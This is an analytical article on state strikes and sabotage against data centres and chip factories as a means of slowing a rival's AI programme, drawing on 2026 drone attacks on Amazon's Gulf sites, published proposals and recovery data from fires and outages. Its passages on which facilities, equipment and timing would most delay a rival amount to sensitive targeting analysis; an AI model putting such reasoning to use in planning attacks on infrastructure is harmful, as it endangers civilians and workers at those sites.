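# Attacks on data centres and chip factories as a means of stopping a rival's AI programme

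## What an attack on a rival's AI programme is meant to achieve

A state could attack data centres and chip factories to try to stop or slow a rival's work on artificial intelligence (AI). The attack could be what strategists call a kinetic strike, using missiles, bombs or drones, or it could be covert sabotage, in which insiders, agents or malicious code do damage that the attacker hopes to hide or deny. Writers on AI safety and military strategy have publicly discussed such attacks since 2023, nearly always with one of two future systems in mind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match human performance across a wide variety of tasks. Superintelligence would far exceed human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. These writers worry that the first state to build such a system could dominate the others, or could lose control of it, with consequences for everyone.

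Drones have already hit data centres, though for other reasons. Iran struck Amazon's sites in the Gulf in March 2026, and in October 2026 Ukraine knocked out three data centres belonging to Yandex, sometimes called Russia's Google. Connor Martin explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (2026) that Ukraine was retaliating for Russian strikes on its own data centres. No state has openly bombed a data centre to keep a rival from developing AGI, so the case for doing so rests on reasoning about what would follow. Much of that reasoning depends on what an AI programme physically consists of.

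### What an explosion can destroy

The largest physical ingredient of an AI programme is compute, or computing power. In July 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, described compute as specialised chips inside massive data centres, which train, improve and run advanced models. Training is a long calculation in which many thousands of chips adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, until its answers improve. The same kinds of chip run the finished model for its users, and researchers need more of them for experiments. The chips are made in factories called fabs and then go through advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory chips into one AI accelerator. A data centre also needs cooling, cabling and a great deal of electricity. Besides hardware, the programme depends on its staff, the algorithms they have developed,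 and the weights of the models they have already trained.

Bombs can wreck chips, buildings and power equipment, which the owner then has to replace. A model's weights are harder to destroy because they are a file that can be copied. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive smaller than a paperback. If the owner keeps copies in several cities, a strike on the building where the model was trained does not affect them. Algorithms are even easier to move, because they are held in papers, code and people's memories. An explosion can kill staff, who cannot be copied, though their colleagues will know much of what they knew.

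The effect of an attack depends heavily on when it happens. Destroying the data centre before training finishes may force the rival to repeat much of the work, though less if it has saved partial results elsewhere. Once the rival has finished training and copied the weights to another site, the same attack takes away its capacity to train a successor and to run the model for very many users at once, but the rival still has the model. Running a single copy needs far fewer chips than training did, so even a small surviving site could keep it in use.

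People who compare AI with nuclear weapons tend to disagree about how exposed an AI programme is to attack. Martin points out that data centres are hard to defend because they are big and immobile, and hard to replace because they are expensive and laborious to build. A speaker in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk on the website of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, stressed instead that nuclear weapons require enrichment plants and leave radiological traces, whereas AGI needs compute, electricity and expertise, which already exist in dozens of facilities around the world, with more every year. Both can be right, since a programme that is spread over many sites and consists partly of files and skills may be hard to destroy even if any one site is easy to hit.

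### Damage, lost compute, lost time, changed behaviour

The argument for an attack therefore depends on four steps. The strike has to do physical damage, the damage has to reduce the rival's compute, the loss of compute has to delay the rival, and the delay has to change what it does, or at least what it can achieve before someone else does. Any of the first three steps can succeed without leading to the next.

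The number of burnt-out buildings is a poor measure of how much capability a rival has lost. In September 2026 Amazon's cloud division concluded that it could not restore data that customers had kept only at two of its Gulf sites, but Martin notes that most customers had by then resumed work in other regions from backups or surviving copies. An AI training run is harder to move than a company's database, since it needs thousands of suitable chips that are idle or that another user gives up. The loss can also come later. Shortly after the Yandex strikes, Ukraine hit a data centre that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building. That attack took away compute Russia expected to have later, and probably little or none that it was using.

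The delay an attack causes is not proportional to the compute it destroys. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute, of which its leading AI project uses 20, and a strike destroys 50 units, including all 20 of the project's. If the government then gives the project 20 of the surviving units from banks, shops and universities, the project is back at its old size, and the delay lasts as long as the transfer takes. This centralisation of compute has limits. Chips scattered over several sites may work together less well than chips in one hall, the rest of the economy loses compute, and the project has less room to grow. If the strike had destroyed 90 units, only 10 would remain, and the project could run at half its old size at most.

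Better algorithms also reduce the effect of an attack. Researchers use the term effective compute for the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. An attack that destroys chips lowers the amount of compute but doesn't make the algorithms less efficient. Suppose a rival loses half its chips, and over the following year its researchers find methods that need half as much computation for the same result. Its effective compute is then back to its level before the attack. It is still lower than it would have been without the attack, because the better methods would have run on twice as many chips. With fewer chips, researchers can also run fewer experiments to find such methods.

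The value of a delay depends on how far the attacker trails its rival. Suppose both programmes return to their old pace after the attack. An attacker that was eight months behind and delayed its rival by twelve would end up four months ahead, but one that was two years behind would still trail by a year. The supercomputers in the Yandex data centres that were struck ran on Nvidia A100s, American-designed chips that Russia cannot easily replace. Martin thinks their loss will probably set Russian AI back further, but he expects almost no effect on the global race because Russia already lags the United States and China by as much as three to five years, according to a Kremlin-aligned university.

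A rival that loses a year to an attack may resume its programme with more money and secrecy, or it may retaliate. An attack can frighten a government into a settlement or provoke it into a crash programme, and the number of chips destroyed does not determine which. A rival may also change course without suffering any damage, if it believes that an attack would otherwise come. Some of the aims people have for such attacks could therefore be achieved by threat alone, while others require actual damage.

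### Halt, delay, deterrence and enforcement

The most ambitious aim, and the hardest to achieve, is to end the rival's programme permanently. The skills, the algorithms and usually the weights survive an attack, and a determined government can buy or make more chips. Ending the programme by force would therefore mean striking again each time the rival rebuilt, occupying the country, or getting its government to give up. The public proposals don't rely on a single attack to end a programme permanently.

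Delay is a more modest aim, and the attacker needs only the first three links to achieve it: damage, lost compute and lost time. But delay is valuable only if it gives the attacker time to do something else, such as overtake the rival, negotiate a treaty or work out how to control the AI systems in question.

Deterrence succeeds when no attack takes place. Theorists distinguish two kinds. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail. For example, a government that expects to lose its data centre before a training run finishes may decide not to start the run. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm that would outweigh the gains even if the act succeeded. The standard example is nuclear retaliation, which would not stop the first missiles from landing but would make launching them ruinous for the attacker.

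Compellence, which is closely related to deterrence, means using threats or force to make a rival stop or reverse something it is already doing. The United States used it in 1962, when it blockaded Cuba to get Soviet missiles off the island. A state can use compellence to halt or delay a rival's AI programme, or to enforce an agreement. The economist Thomas Schelling, who coined the word, thought compellence was usually harder than deterrence, partly because the target has to be seen to give way. A threat made before a rival has committed itself is an attempt to deter, but the same threat becomes an attempt to compel once the data centres are built and the training run is under way.

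The last aim is to enforce an agreement, such as a ban on training models above a certain size. A strike would put the violator's facility out of action, and the threat of one would discourage others from breaking the ban. The attack would not have to achieve as much as in a race between two powers. If most countries have stopped advancing under the agreement, the attacker does not need to gain enough time to overtake a rival, and it may need to hit only one or two sites. But enforcement requires an agreement that the main powers have signed and a reliable way to detect violations.

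A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from gaining a future capability, as when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, before Iraq had a nuclear weapon. A pre-emptive attack aims to forestall an assault that the attacker believes is imminent. Israel gave that justification for destroying Egypt's air force on the ground in June 1967, though historians still argue about how imminent an Egyptian attack was. Bombing a data centre to stop a rival from ever reaching AGI is preventive, unless the rival is about to use its AI in an attack. Writers often call such bombing pre-emptive anyway, which matters because pre-emption has a much stronger claim to count as self-defence.

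### Who has raised the option

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, made the best-known proposal in an essay for TIME magazine in March 2023. He called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries, and for a limit on the computing power anyone may use for training, which would be lowered as algorithms improve. He also wanted states to track sales of the relevant chips. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, he wanted governments to be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and he accepted some risk of war, even nuclear war, as the lesser danger. The purpose of a strike would be to enforce the moratorium. He had no particular rival in mind and no interest in which country leads,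 because he believes a superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it. He has also rejected violence by private individuals, and his proposal was for states to use force under an international agreement.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) describe a deterrence regime called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which each power expects its rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance. Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, restates their claim as a forecast that states fearing for their survival will forcibly stop a rival's race to superintelligence, by cyberattacks on its data centres or even by kinetic strikes on its compute and energy infrastructure. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang include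 kinetic attacks among the options some leaders may contemplate, but add that such attacks are probably unnecessary. In an accompanying article for the general public, TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* (2025), they imagine Washington threatening Beijing with cyberattacks.

That article also uses terms loosely. It refers to "preemptive sabotage" where the paper uses "preventive". It also urges the United States to make clear that a destabilising project "will provoke retaliation". That is deterrence by punishment, whereas MAIM is mostly deterrence by denial, because the sabotaged project fails.

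The third case, and the one that newspapers covered, came from CNAS on 27 August 2026. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes, examines how AGI could alter the competition between the United States and China. Stokes is deputy director of CNAS's Indo-Pacific Security Program and was a national security official under President Obama. He doesn't forecast whether AGI will arrive, but assumes for his analysis that it is imminent or already exists. He doubts that reaching it first would automatically give either country dominance. He considers four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it, and both have it. He warns that these phases may blur together if AGI's emergence is neither discrete nor observable. That would be a serious problem for a preventive attack, because the attacker would want to strike while the rival is on the cusp but might not be able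 to tell when that is.

The recommendations in Stokes's summary are milder than the headlines that followed. He wants the United States to develop a way to track the inputs to AGI and the key performance thresholds of leading systems, and to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China develops it first. The recommendation that bears on the use of force is a scenario exercise to explore when and how Washington might intervene to keep China from getting AGI. Neither the summary nor the introduction mentions strikes on data centres.

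The strikes became part of the story through press coverage. Stokes discussed the report at an online event on 3 September, and the South China Morning Post covered both in one article. The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) ran under the same headline two days later. At the event, Stokes said that agencies including the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency should begin to assess what intelligence they would need to justify such action. This is a call for preparation, which goes a step beyond an exercise but is still some way short of a call to bomb.

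Other outlets went further. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, published by Futurism, reported Stokes as writing that a state which had fallen behind "could" try to sabotage the leader's AGI systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (2026) introduced the same quotation with "should". *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, a later, automatically written entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, left out the exercise and presented the strikes as a proposal.

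Some readers could not find the quotations in the report and accused the press of making them up. They had some grounds for suspicion, because Wilkins ran two remarks together as if Stokes had written both. One described bombing as a major threshold. The other was about working backwards from the technology, and Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?* (2026) places it at the event. Outright invention still seems unlikely. TechRadar quotes a sentence that ranks kinetic attacks last among the options and describes them as the "most dangerous" and the likeliest to escalate. Like the quotation on sabotage, that sentence explains its own terms, and it reads like part of one longer passage that goes through a government's choices in order of risk. If so, Stokes listed bombing as a last resort and warned against it there, which is consistent with a summary in which the only request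 is for an exercise.

Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, responded to the headline version of the report. It called the report highly inflammatory, said that it raised the idea of a "preemptive strike", and likened talk of using force against civilian infrastructure to terrorism.

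## What is lost when a data centre is hit

Most of the wartime evidence on the first two links in the chain, physical damage and lost compute, comes from the Gulf. At the end of February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. A day later Iran replied with swarms of drones, some of them aimed at American data centres, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud company as large as AWS.

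### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, rents out computing from clusters of sites that it calls regions. According to *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026), each region has at least three availability zones, which stand some distance apart but within 100 kilometres of each other. If one zone fails, the others are supposed to take over its work. The region in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) lost two of its three zones.

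According to the log that AWS (2026) published during the outage, the first zone failed on the afternoon of 1 March, when what the company at first called "objects" hit a data centre and started a fire. Firefighters cut the power to the building, including its backup generators. For the rest of that day, Amazon's main storage service kept running normally, and customers who had spread their applications over several zones were unaffected. The second zone lost power the next morning, about seventeen hours after the first. The storage service, which Amazon built to survive the loss of one zone, then began to fail throughout the region, and customers could not start new virtual servers even in the third zone, which no drone had hit. Within minutes of the second failure, AWS was also investigating trouble in Bahrain, where a drone had come down near another of its sites and one zone had lost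 power.

Several of the UAE's largest banks reported disruptions, as did the ride-hailing and delivery company Careem and two payments firms. But the disruptions stayed within the region. Chan contrasts them with earlier AWS outages, in which faulty software disrupted services around the world.

AWS reported structural damage, loss of power and, at some sites, water damage from fighting the fires. Citing earlier accounts of internal reports, Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* adds that one site lost 14 racks of servers, with others affected, and that flooding and failed cooling made matters worse. If that second-hand figure is roughly right, the drones wrecked only a small part of the equipment that stopped working.

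AWS's estimate of the recovery time grew from hours on the first afternoon to at least a day by the following day, and to several months on 30 April. According to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026), the company admitted on 15 September that the data remaining in the first UAE zone and in Bahrain was lost. A second zone in Bahrain had failed in April, taking the whole region offline.

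In September, Hindustan Times counted more than 130 AWS services still disrupted in the UAE and 140 in Bahrain, with five restored in each. The count of five overstates the UAE's recovery, because the services AWS marks as restored there, such as web-address lookup, run across Amazon's worldwide network. In mid-November, more than eight months after the first strike, AWS still listed both regions as disrupted.

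Repairs would probably have taken less than eight months in peacetime, but the fighting went on and Iran hit Bahrain again. Pattanaik (2026), in *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*, relays a Financial Times report of damage to Amazon's operations there at the start of April. On 21 July Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed to have destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles, a claim that Altawell (2026), in *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, could not verify. The region had already been offline for months, so its service record can't show whether the claim is true. Amazon had little reason to install expensive new servers within range of the next attack, particularly once its customers had left. The outage therefore measures how long a company will leave a damaged site out of use in a war zone, which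 may matter more than repair time to an attacker who can keep up the threat.

### Two fires in peacetime

Accidents give a better idea of how long recovery takes in peacetime. In March 2021 a fire destroyed one of four neighbouring data centres that the French company OVHcloud ran in Strasbourg, and burned part of a second. OVHcloud also had to switch off the two that had not burned, and took roughly two weeks to get most of their servers running again. Some customers had kept their backups in the same complex, and lost both their data and the backups.

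The second fire started in September 2025 among lithium batteries at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon. It destroyed 96 computer systems, and operators shut off the rest when the cooling failed, so 647 went down in total. Officials later raised that figure to 709, and restoring all the systems took about three months. The government's online drive for civil servants permanently lost 858 terabytes of files, which had no copy elsewhere because officials had considered the drive too big to back up.

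As in the Gulf, far more equipment shut down than burned, because machines at the same site share power, cooling and fire crews. The undamaged machines were running again within weeks or a few months.

### From cloud sites to AI clusters

The Amazon sites were general cloud facilities that ran bank apps and company databases for many customers. No public evidence suggests that anyone was training a leading AI model in them. The damage to them is therefore much better evidence of how a computing site fails than of how losing one would affect an AI programme.

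Physical damage would affect an AI data centre in much the same way as an ordinary one, since AI chips also stop without power or cooling and are ruined by water. The main difference is that AI racks are denser. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, put the power demand of an ordinary server rack at 5 to 15 kilowatts and that of an AI rack at over 100. Stargate UAE, a large AI site under construction in Abu Dhabi, is due to use an Nvidia system with 72 AI chips per rack. Losing 14 of those racks would destroy 1,008 chips, or about 1% of a cluster of 100,000. The other 99% might be intact but idle for months if the site had no power or cooling. Counting only the destroyed chips would then understate the lost compute a hundredfold until the site was repaired.

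AWS could offer each affected customer a little computing in Europe, Asia or the United States, but a large training run is much harder to move, and few companies would keep a spare cluster idle for it. Hindustan Times gives an estimate of at least $50 billion for each gigawatt of AI capacity, including the servers, so a spare 200-megawatt site would cost about $10 billion. However, a day offline would be less urgent for a laboratory than for a bank, because no customers are waiting on a training run from minute to minute and the laboratory would lose only a day of work.

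Hindustan Times argues that AI data centres are easier targets than cloud sites because they tend to be far larger. Their size does make them easier to find and hit, but it may also make them harder to shut down completely. A campus that covers many square kilometres has many separate halls, and a few drones of the kind that hit Amazon might stop only some of them. How many stop depends on how much equipment the halls share, which varies from site to site.

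### Replacing the building, the power supply and the chips

If a site has burned down, its owner needs a new building, electrical equipment, cooling and chips, and whichever arrives last sets the date.

Building a large data centre from scratch usually takes a year or two, but it can be much faster. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI installed its first 100,000 chips in a disused factory in Memphis in 122 days. It already had the shell of a building and a supply of chips, and it brought in mobile gas turbines to help with power. Four months is therefore a reasonable lower limit for a rich owner who is not under attack.

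Electrical equipment can take longer to replace than the building. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer in the United States in 2025 at 128 weeks, about two and a half years. That figure applies to a buyer placing a new order. An owner with spares or existing orders would wait much less, and a government could take transformers meant for other buyers, just as it could transfer chips. Large cooling units tend to take months to arrive. War can lengthen all these waits. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that the closure of the Strait of Hormuz delayed some data-centre projects in the Gulf.

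How quickly chips can be replaced depends mostly on who owns them. Nvidia and its suppliers make millions of AI chips a year, so an American company that lost 100,000 could probably replace them within months if it paid enough or if the US government gave its order priority. A country under export controls, such as Russia after the strikes on Yandex, has to rely on its own factories, smuggling or chips it already has.

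A data centre that has lost only its power and cooling might be running again in weeks or months, while one that has burned down might need from four months to more than two years. The delay to a country's whole AI programme is usually shorter, because its other sites are still working.

### What survives in a checkpoint

During a long training run, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a file containing the model's current weights and the other numbers needed to resume from that point. Developers save checkpoints mainly because chips often break. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. After most of these, the run resumed from its last checkpoint with little work lost.

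Unlike a broken chip, a missile may also destroy the storage that holds the checkpoint. A copy in another city protects against this and is easy to make. A full checkpoint for a model with a trillion weights takes up around 14 terabytes, compared with two for the finished weights alone, because training needs extra numbers for each weight. A connection of 100 gigabits per second could send the full checkpoint in about twenty minutes. The South Korean drive held sixty times as much data. Laboratories that worry about theft may want fewer copies, but one good copy elsewhere is enough to recover the checkpoint.

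The same damage to a data centre can delay a training run by very different amounts. Suppose a run should take 100 days, an attack destroys the site at the end of day 60, and the newest copy elsewhere is a day old. The attack erases one day of calculation, leaving 41 days of work for another cluster. If the developer has an equally fast one available, the run finishes about a day late, plus the time it takes to clear that cluster of other work. On a cluster half as fast, the remaining work takes 82 days. If every copy was destroyed with the site, the developer has to start again from day one.

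### How much compute is in one place

Vogt and Kollars count more than ten thousand data centres worldwide, but they worry about a future in which much of the economy depends on a few dozen enormous ones. The American plans they list include an 11-gigawatt site in Texas and a 7.2-gigawatt one in Montana, though companies often announce more than they build.

Their figure of 150,000 megawatts for a training cluster of 100,000 chips is too high by a factor of a thousand, and they presumably meant 150 megawatts. The printed figure works out to 1.5 megawatts per chip, but by their own account a whole rack may need little more than a tenth of a megawatt. It also exceeds the capacity of all the world's data centres, which their article implies is about 100 gigawatts. *Iran threatens to "annihilate" Stargate AI data center* (Thubron, 2026) cites a Reuters estimate of roughly 100,000 chips for the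 first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE. That is two kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, which is plausible for a newer chip that uses more power.

The full one-gigawatt first phase of Stargate UAE would hold about 500,000 chips at two kilowatts each. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, 2025) found that the largest known AI cluster in March 2025, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, had about 200,000 chips and drew about 300 megawatts, and that the power demand of the leading cluster had been doubling every year. If that growth continued, the leading cluster would have reached about 850 megawatts by September 2026, so one gigawatt is roughly the size of a leading site today.

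A one-gigawatt site has about 1% of the world's data-centre capacity, but its share of the world's AI compute is several times larger because most data centres do other work. Its share of a single company's compute can be larger still. OpenAI, for example, planned to take one gigawatt of the five-gigawatt campus that includes Stargate UAE. Losing such a site could cripple one developer's plans while leaving the developer's country with most of its compute. Countries also differ in how much compute they have. Pilz and colleagues placed about three quarters of the computing power in their dataset in the United States and 15% in China, though they thought the dataset covered only 10 to 20% of the world's total.

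### What the strikes gained Iran

Iran was trying to influence a war, and nothing suggests that it hoped to slow American AI research. Its Revolutionary Guard said it struck Bahrain because AWS hosts work for the US military there. AWS declined to comment. According to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the US military uses AWS to run the unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, and the military has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its operations. Vogt and Kollars think Iran also wanted to punish American companies and the Gulf organisations that use them, and to threaten more strikes if it did not get what it wanted.

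The threats became explicit on 31 March, when the Revolutionary Guard named 18 companies as targets, including Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and the Emirati AI firm G42. Two days later, IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026) reported the Guard's claim to have hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai. Dubai's government called the claim fake news, but on 4 April it confirmed that debris from an intercepted projectile had fallen on the façade of a building which, according to Lokmat Times' *Iran Attack* (2026), contains Oracle's office. Vogt and Kollars describe this as damage to an Oracle data centre, which the authorities did not confirm. Also in early April, Iran released a video threatening to annihilate Stargate UAE if the United States attacked Iranian power plants.

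If the purpose was to make Washington stop, the strikes did not visibly succeed. The heaviest fighting came in March and April, after the first drones had hit Amazon. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June to end the war, but by July American attacks had increased again. w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) reports that Iran presented the missile strike it claimed that month as retaliation for an American attack on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin. In late October the two sides were still exchanging occasional fire and had no peace agreement. The damage to Amazon may have helped bring about the June memorandum, but it would be very hard to tell, because Iran sent more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the UAE alone, and only a handful are known to have damaged data centres.

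The effect on investment is larger, but investors have largely stayed. EnterpriseAM found that work on more than $100 billion of big AI projects in the Gulf had generally continued, despite a sharp rise in insurance costs. Microsoft announced in September that it would invest over $10 billion in Gulf technology by 2030, of which $2 billion was new. The US government also strengthened its ties to the region in July by letting G42, and American companies operating in the UAE, obtain advanced chips without export licences. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were still due before the end of the year.

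New commitments look less certain. Tahir Gok, a consultant on data centres in the Middle East, told EnterpriseAM that the boards of several international developers had become more cautious about further investment. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI had still not signed its lease, although OpenAI reports good progress. Doug Madory, an internet analyst, compared data centres to ships in the Strait of Hormuz, where hitting two scares the others off. So far, fear seems to have deterred mainly companies that had not yet committed. The war may not be the only reason for their caution, since Gok says that firms are also waiting to see whether the Gulf can attract enough customers.

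The clearest effect of Iran's attacks was on the design of the five-gigawatt campus. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report, describes a likely change from one site in Abu Dhabi to a network of sites across the country, some of them underground. Tehran Times' *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus* (2026) presents this as the collapse of the plan, but the Reuters report it cites does not go that far. Reuters' sources expected the first phase to continue with some added protection, and Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to being final or how it would affect cost and schedule. If the UAE adopts the new plan, the attacks will have made its compute more expensive and harder to hit.

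## What is lost when a chip factory is hit

The drones in the Gulf destroyed computers that Amazon already owned. An attack on a chip factory would leave every installed computer running but cut off the supply of new ones. Economists would call a country's installed chips a stock and the chips it receives each month a flow.

Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and receives 10 more each month. Without an attack, it would have 340 units after two years. If an attacker destroys half of the installed chips, the country drops to 50 units, but it is back at 100 after five months and has 290 after two years. If the attacker destroys the fabs instead, the country keeps its 100 units and can still train anything it could have trained before, but after two years it still has only 100.

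Deliveries would continue for some months after an attack. A chip spends three months or more in the fab and then goes through packaging, testing and assembly, and chips that had already left the fab would survive.

An attack on fabs sets a rival back most if it comes years before the training run that matters, when most of the chips for that run have not yet been made. The same pattern appears in quantitative models of such attacks. By the time a rival is visibly close to superintelligence, it probably has most of the chips it needs, so an attacker who waits for clear evidence will be too late to achieve much by hitting fabs.

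### Who makes AI chips

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI accelerators but owns no fabs. Google and Amazon design their own, and Huawei is the leading designer in China. Designs are files, so they would survive an attack on a factory, just as model weights would. But engineers design each chip for one manufacturer's process, and adapting a large chip to another company's fab often takes a year or more.

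Lithography machines use light to print circuits onto silicon discs called wafers. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. According to *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*, a May 2024 Bloomberg report in the Bangkok Post, each machine is about the size of a city bus and costs more than €200 million. The Dutch government does not allow ASML to sell them to China.

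ASML's biggest customer for these machines is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips to other companies' designs. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC had 72.5% of the world's contract chipmaking, South Korea's Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC had 5.4%, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Counterpoint Research (2026), which counts slightly differently, put TSMC at 75% in the third quarter. In *Foundry 2.0*, Zeng (2026) expects TSMC's share for the year to be 44%, but his total includes companies that make chips for themselves.

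These shares cover chips of every kind, including those for phones and cars as well as data centres. For the most advanced chips, Bangkok Post puts Taiwan's share in 2024 at around 90%. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that TSMC's competitors Intel and Samsung both had chips of the newest generation, called 2-nanometre, on the market early in 2026, some months before TSMC's first was due. They may not be able to make many, however. Counterpoint Research thinks Samsung still has to get more working chips out of each wafer to win large orders.

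TSMC makes its most advanced chips mainly in Taiwan. Its first fab in Arizona has made 4-nanometre chips since late 2024, while its existing fabs in Japan and China make older kinds. Krish Sankar, an analyst at TD Cowen, expects TSMC to add 3-nanometre capacity in Taiwan as well as in Arizona and possibly Japan (Lapedus, 2026, *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*). Most new equipment is still going to East Asia. Taiwan and South Korea accounted for 63% of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter, and the United States for 13% (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*).

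An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, make most of it. Nearly all the rest comes from Micron, an American company that makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan. TSMC does most of the advanced packaging, mainly in Taiwan. Counterpoint Research found that demand for this packaging still exceeded supply in the third quarter of 2026.

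China has its own, smaller supply chain, in which SMIC makes Huawei's AI processors. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it prints fine patterns in several passes on older equipment, which takes longer and spoils more chips. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, concludes that China cannot make advanced chips cheaply or in large numbers. Jeffrey Kessler, a senior US export-control official, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, when Nvidia was selling millions. The Chinese government is spending heavily to catch up. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, reports an investment of close to $100 billion through one state fund. According to Tom's Hardware, China bought 23% of the equipment ASML sold in the third quarter of 2026, presumably all older types.

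### Rebuilding a leading-edge fab

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and started construction in April 2021. It began installing machines in December 2022, ran test wafers in April 2024 and reached volume production in the last quarter of that year, about three and a half years after construction started and two years after the first machines arrived.

Most of those two years went on what chipmakers call qualification. Technicians have to install and calibrate hundreds of machines. Engineers then run test wafers to find which steps cause defects. Each round of corrections is slow because a wafer takes months to pass through roughly a thousand steps. Customers also test sample chips for reliability before ordering in volume.

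TSMC blamed a shortage of skilled workers for some of the delay in Arizona and brought in technicians from Taiwan. It builds faster at home, where it broke ground on a large fab in Tainan in January 2018 and was producing in volume in the first half of 2020. Two to four years is therefore a fair range for one new fab in peacetime. If an attacker had destroyed Taiwan's fabs, the technicians who helped in Arizona might be dead, cut off, or needed at several sites at once.

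The EUV machines could take even longer to replace than the buildings. ASML (2026) said it could make around 65 of its standard EUV model in 2026 and planned to raise that by 30%, to about 85, in 2027. It had shipped more than 200 by May 2024 and has sold dozens a year since, so the world probably has over 300. If an attack destroyed 150 of them, replacing them would take ASML's entire output for 21 months at the 2027 rate, leaving none for Samsung, Intel and the memory makers. If TSMC received only 38 machines a year, the number Sankar expects it to get in 2027, it would need almost four years.

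ASML has little spare capacity to replace lost machines quickly. Jacob (2026) reports in *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years* that ASML's advanced machines take more than a year from order to delivery and that the company does not expect to meet demand in 2027 or 2028. The first phase of its second Dutch campus will not be ready until 2029. Governments could still redirect machines that other customers had ordered.

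Governments could also redirect the output of surviving fabs, since AI needs relatively few wafers. A wafer holds about 60 of the largest processors. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator uses two of these, which TSMC's Arizona fab began making in 2025. If a third of the processors are defective, each wafer provides enough for 20 accelerators. TSMC originally planned the fab for 20,000 wafers a month, enough for 400,000 accelerators a month, or nearly five million a year. To get that many, the US government would have to take the whole fab away from its other customers, settle for an older design, and find enough memory and packaging. In 2025 TSMC still had to send the Arizona processors to Taiwan for packaging.

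### What accidents show about recovery

No country has bombed a leading-edge fab. Ukraine has struck Kremniy El, a Russian company that makes much older types of chips for weapons, more than once since 2024. Reliable accounts of the repairs there are scarce, and accidents at fabs are better documented.

In March 2021 a machine caught fire in a fab in Naka, Japan, owned by Renesas, a leading maker of chips for cars. The fire burned about 600 square metres, or 5% of the cleanroom on that floor, but smoke contaminated a much larger area. Renesas restarted production after four weeks and needed about three months to return to its earlier level, even though carmakers sent their own staff to help.

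The previous month, a winter storm had left Texas short of electricity, and the local utility told Samsung to shut down its fab in Austin. There was no fire, but normal production did not return for about six weeks. Samsung estimated the lost output at 71,000 wafers.

TSMC recovered much faster from the earthquake that struck near Hualien in April 2024, Taiwan's strongest in 25 years. More than 70% of its machines were working again within ten hours, and its fabs had almost fully recovered by the third day. The EUV machines were undamaged. TSMC had designed its fabs for earthquakes, and most of them are on the other side of the island. TrendForce's *Global Hi-Tech Industry Research Report* (2026) describes another quick recovery at Vanguard, a smaller Taiwanese chipmaker, after an accidental rooftop fire in 2026 that spared the fab's cleanroom.

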